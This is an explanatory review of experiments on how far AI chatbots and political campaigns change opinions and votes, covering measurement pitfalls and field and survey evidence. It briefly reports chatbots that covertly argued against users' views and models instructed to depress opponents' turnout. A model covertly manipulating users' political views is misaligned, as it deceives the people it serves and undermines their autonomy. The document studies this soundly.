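# How much language models change political opinions, compared with the minimal effects of campaigns

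## What a persuasion experiment measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent arguments for a policy or a candidate on request. Since 2023, researchers have run randomised experiments to measure how far such text changes political opinions. The effects can be large. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI moved attitudes by ten percentage points or more, usually in a single conversation of a few minutes. By contrast, door-knocking, phone calls and advertising change very few people's choice of candidate in general elections, a finding called the minimal-effects baseline.

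A similar contrast appears within one experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of the quiet treatment moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) states that AI out-persuades human experts in studies, yet there is no evidence of such persuasion outside them. Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict depends on what each kind of experiment measures.

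### Random assignment and the control group

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. A computer picks 500 of them at random to talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge. The other 500, the control group, talk with a chatbot about gardening. Before the conversations, both groups average 48. Afterwards, the first group averages 58 and the control group 50.

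The average treatment effect is 8 points, the difference between the groups at the end. The first group rose by 10, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering the same question twice made people think about traffic. Because chance alone decided which chatbot each person talked to, the difference is the effect of the treatment plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. If the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points (roughly, the typical distance from the average), that noise gives the estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 11. The same average could come from everyone shifting by 8 points, or from one person in ten shifting by 80 with the rest unmoved.

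*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) defines the persuasive effect this way, as the difference in average opinion after treatment between people who had a persuasive conversation and people who did not. Some published figures are instead changes from before a conversation to after it, like the 10 in the road-charge example. For example, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, report that a chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points "in the control group". All 1,500 of their British participants talked with the same persuasive chatbot, and the control group was the one that saw no notice about it. The design suits their question of what such notices do, but nobody can tell from it how much of the 12.6-point change would have happened without the chatbot.

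The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so that both groups spent time typing to a machine. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed theirs an unrelated video. They also compared the chatbot with a video of a human advocate and found no distinguishable difference, although both moved opinion relative to the unrelated video. A comparison between two persuaders can therefore show no effect even when both persuade well.

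### One shift in several units

Persuasion studies report effects in points on a 0 to 100 scale, the share of people on one side of a question, standard deviations or, for elections, vote share. There is no fixed rate for converting one measure into another. Two invented towns of 100 people show why, if we count anyone who answers above 50 as a supporter.

Suppose people in two towns answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 dividing the two sides. In the first town, 30 people answer 20, 40 answer 48 and 30 answer 80. A message raises every answer by 4 points, so the 40 people who answered 48 change sides. In the second town, half the people answer 20 and half answer 80. The message raises every answer there by 20 points, but nobody changes sides.

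| | Shift on the 0–100 scale | Shift in standard deviations | Change in the share of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 4 points | 0.17 | up 40 in 100 |
| Second town | 20 points | 0.67 | none |

By the first two measures the message in the second town was several times stronger. By the third it did nothing at all.

Real experiments show the same discrepancy between the average change in opinion and the share of people counted as persuaded. In their first study, Chen, Kalla and colleagues averaged three questions with five answers each, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and the chatbot moved that average by 0.363 of a step. Five answers span four steps, so this is about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. When one of the three questions was recoded as support or no support, support rose by about 13 percentage points. The recoding counted neutral answers as no support, so someone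 who moved from neutral to mild agreement counted as a new supporter, but someone who moved from strong disagreement to neutral was not counted as having changed.

Unit labels can also mislead readers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a later benchmark of newer models, reports an average effect of 0.203 "scale points" on an immigration question. The scale is the recoded one, from 0 to 1, so the figure means 20 people in a hundred. A reader who took it for a fifth of a step on the five-answer scale would read it as about 5 points out of 100. Researchers also use "percentage point" both for one point of average agreement and for one person in a hundred.

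Standard deviations make effects on different scales comparable, but they depend on how divided people were to begin with. The 8-point effect on the road charge is 0.32 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, and 0.5 if it is 16. Kalla reports two effects both ways, with 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations corresponding to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The larger effect is about ten times the smaller in standard deviations and about twenty times in percentage points, though rounding makes the second ratio imprecise. If opinions had followed a bell curve and everyone had moved by the same amount, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations could have changed the answers of at most 14% of people, wherever the cutoff between yes and no fell. Either many participants were close to that cutoff, or they moved by different amounts, or answers to that question changed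 more than the overall measure did.

Vote share is even further from what a persuasion experiment measures, because it counts only people who vote and only whom they choose. If one voter in a hundred switches from one of two candidates to the other, the second candidate's share rises by one point and the margin shifts by two. A ten-point rise in warmth toward a candidate may not change anyone's vote. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, but still preferring white wine.

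### Surveys, ordinary life and the people who take part

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) defines a survey experiment as one in which people fill in a questionnaire on their own, with both the treatment and the questions that measure its effect contained in it. In a field experiment, people receive the message in ordinary life, where they can shut the door or look away. Kalla's eight-week trial is a field experiment because the chatbot argued only when the topic came up naturally.

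Survey participants may be required to pay attention to a message that a campaign's audience could ignore. Chen, Kalla and colleagues note that their participants had to watch the video and were told to watch it carefully. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how large the effect of such a video would be as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. All of them expected a smaller effect than in the survey, with a median guess of 14% of the survey effect and a range from 1% to 60%.

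Part of the shrinkage arises because the average includes people who never take part. Suppose the road-charge campaign texts 1,000 randomly chosen residents an invitation to talk with its chatbot, and doesn't contact another 1,000. One hundred accept, and the conversation moves their opinions by 8 points on average. Across everyone invited, the average shift is 0.8 points. The 0.8 is the effect on everyone assigned to receive an invitation, so it measures what the invitations achieved. The 8 is the effect on those who took part, whom statisticians call compliers.

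To estimate the effect on the people who took part, researchers divide the effect on everyone assigned to get the text by the share who accepted, which gives 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. They cannot just compare the hundred who accepted with the residents who got no text, because people who agree to discuss road charges with a machine differ from people who ignore the invitation. The division is valid if the invitation alone changes no minds and nobody in the other group finds the chatbot.

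In surveys, the effect on everyone assigned and the effect on compliers tend to be similar because the questionnaire requires participation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could not continue until they had chatted for two rounds, whereas, as the two researchers note, people targeted by a real campaign could ignore the chatbot. Outside surveys, the gap can be wide, and a small average effect on everyone assigned is hard to detect. Detecting a rise of one percentage point when support is near 50% takes at least 20,000 people in each group, unless the researchers also know what participants thought beforehand.

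### Demand effects and dropout

Demand effects occur when participants guess what a study is for and answer so as to confirm it. Mummolo and Peterson distinguish them from changes caused merely by being observed and from the wish to give socially acceptable answers. AI persuasion experiments seem prone to demand effects, because a chatbot argues for a policy for ten minutes and the next screen asks participants about that policy.

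Direct tests have found little experimenter demand. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset the hypothesis. The results did not change on average, even when the researchers offered money for answering as expected. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) deliberately induced demand in 11 standard economics tasks and found bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. Still, 0.13 is more than a third of the effect of Kalla's open conversation and nearly four times the effect of the stealth treatment, where participants had less of a cue to respond to.

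None of those tests involved a long argument with a machine, but two findings from AI experiments come closer. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take, the average shift fell from 12.6 points to 6.3. If participants had been trying to please the researchers, they should have moved at least as far once they knew the direction. However, the notice described a campaign's aims, not the researchers', so it may have provoked resistance that outweighed any wish to please. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that demand is an unlikely explanation because they could still detect an effect five to ten months later, which is hard to attribute to politeness on the day. That counts against demand as the whole explanation, but demand could still explain part of the immediate effect, most of which had faded by then.

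Asking the same question before and after the conversation may also distort the results, because people may stick to their first answer to be consistent or notice what the study is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers can largely dismiss this concern. According to *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, however, that conclusion rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

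Differential dropout can bias the result when it happens after random assignment. Suppose the road-charge chatbot persuades nobody but annoys 50 of its 500 participants into quitting. If those 50 average 12 on the scale, the average among the remaining 450 is 52 instead of 48, and the chatbot appears to have shifted opinion by 4 points. People who leave before assignment cannot cause this error, though their absence narrows the range of people the result describes.

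Researchers therefore check whether dropout differs between groups. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found no significant difference, although one of three tests came close, and leaving out the group concerned barely changed the estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues lost 3.5% to 5% of participants after the conversations began, and in two of their four studies the loss was uneven. They applied Lee bounds, which trim the group that retained more people, first by removing its highest answers and then by removing its lowest. AI's advantage over human persuaders held in both cases. Uneven dropout is a greater risk in follow-up surveys, because more people drop out. Of the 5,198 people in Chen, Kalla and colleagues' first study, 3,412 answered again five weeks later.

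### From one conversation to a population

A conversation that moves its participants by some amount moves the population by less. A product of five factors keeps account of the difference:

population shift = reach × uptake × immediate effect × retention × share not cancelled

- Reach is the share of the population that meets the persuasive message at all.
- Uptake is the share of those reached who attend to the message or take part in the conversation.
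- The immediate effect is the persuasive effect on those people, measured directly afterwards against a control group.
- Retention is the share of that effect still present on the date of interest, such as election day.
- The share not cancelled is what remains once opposing influences have had their say. It equals one if nobody pushes back and zero if the other side undoes the whole gain, and it turns negative if the other side gains more than it lost.

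The first two factors extend a distinction that Chen, Kalla and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Only the immediate effect has a unit, so the population shift is measured in that same unit. If the experiment measured agreement with a policy, the population shift is a change in agreement, and estimating a change in votes takes a separate step.

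A survey experiment sets reach and uptake close to one and, without a follow-up, measures only the immediate effect. A field experiment that contacts voters, asks about their choice weeks later and averages over everyone assigned to be contacted measures the product of uptake, immediate effect and retention. A survey experiment can therefore find a large effect and a field experiment a small one, and both can be right. Neither measures how much a rival's persuasion would offset the effect, because the rival reaches both the treated group and the control group.

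The factors in the formula may depend on one another, so their product can be wrong. Suppose half of the people reached would move by 10 points if they talked with the chatbot and half would not move at all. The average effect is 5 points, and with an uptake of one in five the product gives 1 point across everyone reached. But the true figure is zero if everyone who accepts comes from the half who would not move, and 2 points if they all come from the other half. A campaign that contacts everybody may also provoke its rivals to respond. Hackenburg and colleagues add that any estimate of AI's net effect on society needs to account for what the conversation replaces. A chatbot that replaces an equally persuasive leaflet for the same side adds no persuasion overall.

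## Why political science expects campaigns to change few votes

The expectation that campaigns change few votes dates from the 1940s. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed the same residents of Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign and found that few switched sides. Their book, *The People's Choice* (1948), concluded that the campaign mostly strengthened preferences people already had or brought out dormant ones. Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) made a similar argument about the mass media in general, and the view became known as the minimal-effects thesis.

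A panel study cannot show why opinions didn't change when, as in Erie County, everyone could hear from both parties. Perhaps neither party persuaded anyone, or each won over as many people as the other and the gains cancelled out. Critics argued for the second explanation, and in 2015 the political scientist Gary Jacobson wrote in a review that the minimal effects thesis had not held up. Kalla and Broockman revived a strong form of the thesis in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). They argued that most of the evidence against it came from studies without random assignment, from primaries, or from measurements taken long before election day.

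When voters are randomly assigned to be contacted by a campaign, the opponent's efforts can't hide the effect of that contact, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group reaches both groups equally. If the two groups still vote alike, the contact changed few votes.

### What the field experiments found

Kalla and Broockman looked for every public study that credibly estimated how contact or advertising by American campaigns affected voters' choice of candidate. They found 40, covering mail, phone calls, door-knocking, leaflets, television and online advertisements. Most were randomised, and in all of them a real campaign chose whom to contact. Where they could, Kalla and Broockman used the effect on people the campaign actually reached, so failure to reach voters does not explain most of the small estimates.

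Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), so the best guess is that it persuades about one voter in 800. The results varied no more from study to study than would be expected by chance. The average was also close to zero, at −0.02 points, in experiments that randomised whole precincts and didn't rely on voters' own reports, so the use of surveys doesn't explain the lack of a larger effect.

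That interval is narrow largely because one mail experiment by Alan Gerber, which estimated an effect of 0.01 points with a margin of about half a point either way, carries nearly three-quarters of the weight. The other estimates average about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That average is still small, but those experiments alone don't establish that the effect is zero. The evidence on personal contact was weaker still. The eight existing studies of calls and visits close to an election averaged −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is consistent with either a modest gain or a sizeable backlash.

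Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies of their own in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organisation affiliated with the AFL-CIO labour federation. Seven were randomised experiments. The other two compared how opinions changed over time among voters Working America did and did not contact. This method requires the stronger assumption that, without the contact, both groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount.

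In the experiments, Working America first recruited voters by mail for online surveys with dozens of questions on political, social and cultural topics, so that voters would not connect the surveys with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked on these voters' doors and delivered either a persuasive message or a placebo message on another subject, using scripts that began identically. Only people who had come to the door received the follow-up survey, so the researchers could compare those who heard the pitch with similar people who would have heard it if assigned to it.

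The persuasive script was a short conversation. The canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and which candidate the voter preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. These experiments therefore already included a simple version of choosing the argument to suit the listener.

The randomised canvassing had a pooled effect of −0.005 standard deviations when measured within two months of the 2016 election. That is about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction by Kalla and Broockman's conversion, with an interval of roughly two points either side. When they combined their late-campaign studies with older studies of personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

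Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Its visits also raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in 2016. Other canvassers had not worn the voters out either, since the vast majority had received no other persuasive visit.

### Early effects that disappear, and a few that do not

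Contacting voters long before a general election looks much more effective if researchers measure the effect straight away. These immediate estimates averaged 2.1 percentage points, or 3.2 without one study that tested seven kinds of contact and found little effect, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Four studies tracked this decline directly, and three of them also tested the same kind of contact again late in the campaign. Their estimates are below, in percentage points.

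| Contact and election | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislatures | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Door-knocking, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Door-knocking, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

All four effects in the first numerical column are statistically significant, and none of the others are. There is stronger evidence that early effects disappear than that late contact fails even on the day, because the late estimates have standard errors of about two points. The effect of late mail, at 1.6 points, is statistically hard to tell apart from that of early mail, at 3.0. The difference is clearer in Ohio, where canvassing in late August and early September moved opinion about the Senate race, but the same programme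 from late September onwards did not.

Researchers usually run survey experiments outside a campaign and measure the effects immediately. Campaign contact also seems to work under those conditions, so timing matters when comparing the two.

Campaigns also had effects when a candidate was unusual and they targeted voters unusually carefully. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who shared its position, many of whom were unaware that the Republican incumbent did not always share it. The letters shifted the vote by 3.9 points. In Ohio in 2016, Working America used its earlier experiment to identify persuadable voters, and its later canvassing raised support for Hillary Clinton by about 2.8 points.

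Such targeting is hard to do by intuition. In North Carolina, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor for backing a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards the governor's opponent, but white voters moved away, and the organisation learned this only by running the experiment. It then dropped many white voters from its lists.

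In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a summary for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman estimate the gain from targeting voters based on experiments, rather than polls and intuition, at 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. These figures don't measure the effect of contacting voters compared with not contacting them. Kalla and Broockman also warn that a few significant results among so many null ones could be due to chance.

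### Advertisements: small effects, but not zero

Studies of advertising find slightly different results, partly because survey experiments can recruit enough people to detect effects of around one point. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week the polling company YouGov assigned a representative sample of Americans to watch either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Across 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, the average advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. It moved intended votes by 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

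A small average effect could hide large effects on particular people or from particular messages. Coppock and colleagues designed the series to look for these and found little evidence of them. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and so did people inside and outside battleground states. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger archive to show that the average effect is not exactly zero, at least in surveys. It analyses 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from the company Swayable, covering 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Swayable agreed to provide every eligible experiment, so no campaign could withhold unfavourable results.

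Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The average advertisement moved the rating by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Counting each respondent as for or against the candidate gave similar results. The 2018 average is the least reliable, because people in the placebo group more often answered "no opinion" and the analysis left those answers out.

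Everyone in Hewitt and colleagues' analysis answered questions immediately after being shown an advertisement, yet a professional advertisement moved the presidential vote by less than a point. Inattention and forgetting can reduce that effect further in the field, but they cannot explain why it was so small immediately after viewing.

Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside surveys. Their simulations use an earlier estimate that each net vote costs $200 in television advertising, so $5 million buys 25,000 votes, which is a tiny share of a large state's electorate but enough to decide a very close race. They also found that individual advertisements were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than the average, so a campaign can gain by testing several. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that such research probably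 overstates real effects, because it isolates one element from the noise of politics or takes place when voters' party identities are not fully active.

Field experiments on advertising face the opposite complaint, that they test too small a dose. The pollster Mark Mellman compared them to checking people's health after they eat a single potato chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger dose in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. The left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states, and withheld the ads from a random group of voters. People whom the platforms matched saw an average of 754 ad impressions.

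The researchers could measure only whether people voted, not for whom. Across two million voters, the programme changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among Biden leaners and fell by 0.3 among Trump leaners, and the difference between these effects was barely statistically significant. The experiment is only indirect evidence about persuasion, since Trump leaners may have stayed at home because they thought less of Trump or simply because they lost enthusiasm.

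*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured vote choice. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta removed political advertisements from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 of these advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on candidate favourability, turnout, political knowledge or polarisation. It also had no detectable effect on votes after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

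This was an imperfect test of persuasion, though. Only 26% of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw were meant to persuade. Almost half asked for donations, and campaigns mostly showed their advertisements to their own supporters.

The null result on votes is also imprecise. Allcott and colleagues estimate that seeing the advertisements gained the viewer's own party 2 net votes per 100 users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. A voter who switches sides counts twice in that measure, so 2 net votes could mean that one person in 100 switched. The upper end of the interval is 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, compared with about six in an earlier estimate for television, so the experiment cannot rule out that Facebook advertising was good value.

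Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that digital advertisements had a small effect on election returns, consistent with the survey results. They randomised advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions and measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct.

### Why so few votes move

A campaign can win a vote by telling voters something new or by getting them to give more weight to something they already know. Kalla and Broockman argue that both methods lose their effect as a general election approaches. By then, news coverage has exposed voters to most of what a campaign could tell them, and they have retained what they care to. Emphasizing one consideration works best when nobody is emphasizing a different one. Earlier experiments on framing found that people who hear both sides of a debate often show no framing effect.

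Besides cancelling votes a campaign has won, rival messages can stop it from persuading people in the first place. This is why experiments that rule out cancelling can still find no effect.

Party labels also limit how many votes a campaign can change. Most American voters now agree with their party on the issues they hold opinions about, so a fact about a candidate's platform rarely gives them a reason to vote for the other party. The North Carolina canvassing allows a test of this, because the canvassers left literature about both the governor and a state Supreme Court race in which the ballot showed no party. In the randomised experiment, the effect was 0.18 standard deviations, or about 9 points, in the court race, compared with 0.07 standard deviations for governor. The estimates are rough, and some voters may have had the leaflet beside them as they answered the survey, but the effect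 was larger in the race without party labels, as we would expect if labels make voters harder to persuade.

Inattention may also explain why campaigns change few votes. Zaller argues that people with little interest in politics may never receive the message. This surely matters for banner advertisements, but it does not explain the canvassing results, because the canvasser had spoken to each of those voters face to face.

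This leaves party loyalty and prior knowledge, which are hard to separate because the voters who know a candidate well are often the most committed. Suppose a voter's opinion of a candidate is the average of everything the voter has heard, with each item scored from 0 to 100. A voter who has heard four items averaging 50, and then hears one scored 100, moves to 60. A voter who has heard 99 items averaging 50 moves to 50.5 after hearing the same new item. Loyalty plays no part in this difference, because both voters give the new item the same weight as every other. This is a simple version of Bayesian updating, in which new evidence shifts a belief less when the belief already rests on a lot of evidence.

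Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tried to distinguish the two explanations using four survey experiments with 113,742 people and 291 messages during the 2020 presidential election. Voters moved more when they learned about the candidate they knew less about, and messages with more information persuaded more. Some people abandoned their own party's candidate. If loyalty were the only explanation, even new information should do little to make partisans defect. Coppock's doctoral thesis, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), reports compatible results from 20 survey experiments on political issues, in which people moved slightly in the direction of the information they received.

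The archive of campaign advertisements fits this account only in part. Effects were larger in the less prominent races of 2020 than in the presidential race, as one would expect if voters knew less about the candidates. But Hewitt and colleagues found no consistent advantage for advertisements that offered facts, whether new or not. Their evidence is weaker on this point because nobody assigned facts to advertisements at random, so factual advertisements may differ from others in many ways. Even so, campaigns cannot yet rely on adding information to make a thirty-second video more persuasive.

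How much AI can persuade voters depends on why they resist campaigns. Being better informed would help an AI little if voters resist out of loyalty, but if they resist because they already know what campaigns tell them, an AI that can tell them something new might do considerably better, particularly in races that get little coverage.

### Where the baseline stops

Nearly all the experiments behind the minimal-effects baseline took place in the United States. Even there, Kalla and Broockman found larger effects when voters could not rely on party labels. On ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a law, campaign contact moved the vote by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). In primaries the average was 4.5 points, but the size of that effect is very uncertain (interval −1.4 to 10.4). The ballot-measure figure is better supported, although 12 of its 23 estimates come from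 a single mail experiment.

Opinions on policy differ from choices between candidates. A voter can come to favour a higher minimum wage without reconsidering which party to support, and most people have heard far less about a given policy than about a presidential candidate. Human persuaders can also change opinions on policy, as the advocate's video did in Chen, Kalla and colleagues' experiment. If AI experiments on policy find larger effects than field experiments on candidates, the difference may therefore be due more to the topic than to the use of AI.

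The main case of lasting persuasion by humans also concerns issues. In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a long, non-judgmental conversation with a voter at the door, asking about the voter's experiences and sharing some in return instead of reciting arguments. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested the method in southern Florida. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, and it stayed higher after voters had seen opposing arguments.

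In later experiments on attitudes to immigrants and transgender people, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters. In the first experiment, conversations that used arguments alone had no effect. Adding the non-judgmental exchange of stories changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. This was less than a quarter of the immediate effect of the single open AI conversation in Kalla's eight-week trial. The conversations also required trained canvassers and willing listeners, and they concerned prejudice and policy rather than candidates.

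Most of the field experiments measured the effect of a single contact rather than a whole campaign. Many effects too small to detect could add up, and the experiments provide little evidence about television advertising, on which campaigns spend much of their money. They also don't measure the effects of a candidate changing position or of slower influences such as years of partisan television.

### What the baseline predicts for AI

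Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to contact American voters in the last two months of a contested general election and argue for one of the two major-party candidates. If the chatbot is about as persuasive as the canvassers and callers in these experiments, it should shift vote choice by around half a percentage point among the people it talks to, and probably by less than two. If it talks to them in spring and researchers ask about their vote the same day, an effect of two to six points would be ordinary, and most or all of it should disappear by November. On a ballot measure, an effect of three points would be normal for a human campaign.

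A chatbot could move opinion on a policy by ten points in a survey without contradicting the expectation that campaigns change few votes, but it would contradict that expectation if it talked to voters in October and changed several votes in a hundred, with the effect still detectable on election day.

These experiments do not show whether a chatbot would persuade voters more than a canvasser does. Working America's canvassers had one researched script and a few minutes on a doorstep, while a language model can answer each objection and supply facts for as long as the voter keeps typing. Broockman and Kalla's results give some reason to think this could matter, but argument alone failed in the deep-canvassing experiment, which is some reason for doubt. Measuring how much more the models persuade than people do, and on which questions, requires experiments with the models themselves.

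## How far AI messages and conversations move opinions

The earliest experiments tested single messages. A model wrote a short text, participants read it once, and researchers compared its effect with that of human writing. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested whether such texts change minds about proposed policies. Earlier work had often measured how favourably people viewed AI-written messages, but people can think well of a message and keep their opinion. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models from around the launch of ChatGPT, and they persuaded about as well as ordinary people recruited online to write messages. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3 with human propagandists in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*

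Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, compared GPT-4's messages with those of professional political consultants, a more demanding standard than people recruited online. They showed 4,955 Americans, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, one message on each of three issues: vaccine mandates, deportations, and whether American elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages moved opinion 3.0 points further on a 100-point scale than the consultants' did when arguing for a statement, and 2.4 points further when arguing against it. Telling GPT-4 to write in the language of the reader's own party made messages arguing for a statement about one point more persuasive and messages arguing against it about one point less persuasive, but both differences could easily be chance. Participants identified the party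 GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, so the imitation may not have been very good.

GPT-4's advantage over the consultants came almost entirely from right-leaning messages and was largest for the case against vaccine mandates, at 6.3 points. On the left-leaning side of each issue, the two did about equally well. The gap may be due as much to the consultants as to GPT-4, since a professional who thinks elections are fair may not write the best case that they are rigged.

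*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the seven eligible studies up to May 2025 that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The studies included 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point.

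The average combines very different experiments. Some participants read a short GPT-3 message about vaccination, others had a long political conversation with Anthropic's Claude, and one study measured whether a persuader could steer people's answers in a quiz. Some studies measured opinions, but one asked only how effective the message seemed. Nearly half of the participants came from Chen, Kalla and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which the human persuader was a video. Chance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between the estimates. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the format and the topic together explained 82% of the differences between studies, but with only 12 estimates, three factors can easily explain that much by chance.

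Rough parity is therefore a fair description of models up to early 2025, especially for single messages. It wasn't obvious then that conversations would persuade more than single messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting the reader interact with the model was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

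### Conversations before three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with a language model change which candidate people prefer in a national election, where the minimal-effects baseline predicts the least movement. In late August and early September 2024, they recruited 2,306 Americans through online survey panels. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and named either the policy issue or the personal quality that mattered most to them. Each then had a three-round conversation with a model randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The researchers told the model which candidate the participant preferred and how strongly, and instructed it to be polite and stick to facts.

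Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election, in which Mark Carney faced Pierre Poilievre, and with 2,118 Poles before that year's presidential election, whose main candidates were Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. The table shows how far apart the two groups in each country ended up, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the model. Other participants in those countries talked to restricted versions, such as one banned from using facts, which was much less persuasive.

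| Election | Gap in candidate preference (points on the 0–100 scale) | Gap in stated vote (people in a hundred) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

These gaps differ from the usual measure of a persuasive effect because the candidate experiments had no control group. Everyone talked to a model that argued for one candidate or the other, so each gap adds together two effects in opposite directions. If the two models were equally persuasive, each moved its participants by half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland.

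In the United States, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris between the start and end of a conversation with the pro-Harris model. In all three countries, the models moved opponents of their candidate more than supporters, partly because many supporters had already given the most extreme answer and could not move further. In Canada and Poland, about 10% of people who did not initially support the model's candidate changed their stated vote in that candidate's favour.

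The model also had instructions to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other side's supporters less likely. In the United States, supporters' own estimates of how likely they were to vote rose by about 2.5 points out of 100, but opponents' estimates did not fall.

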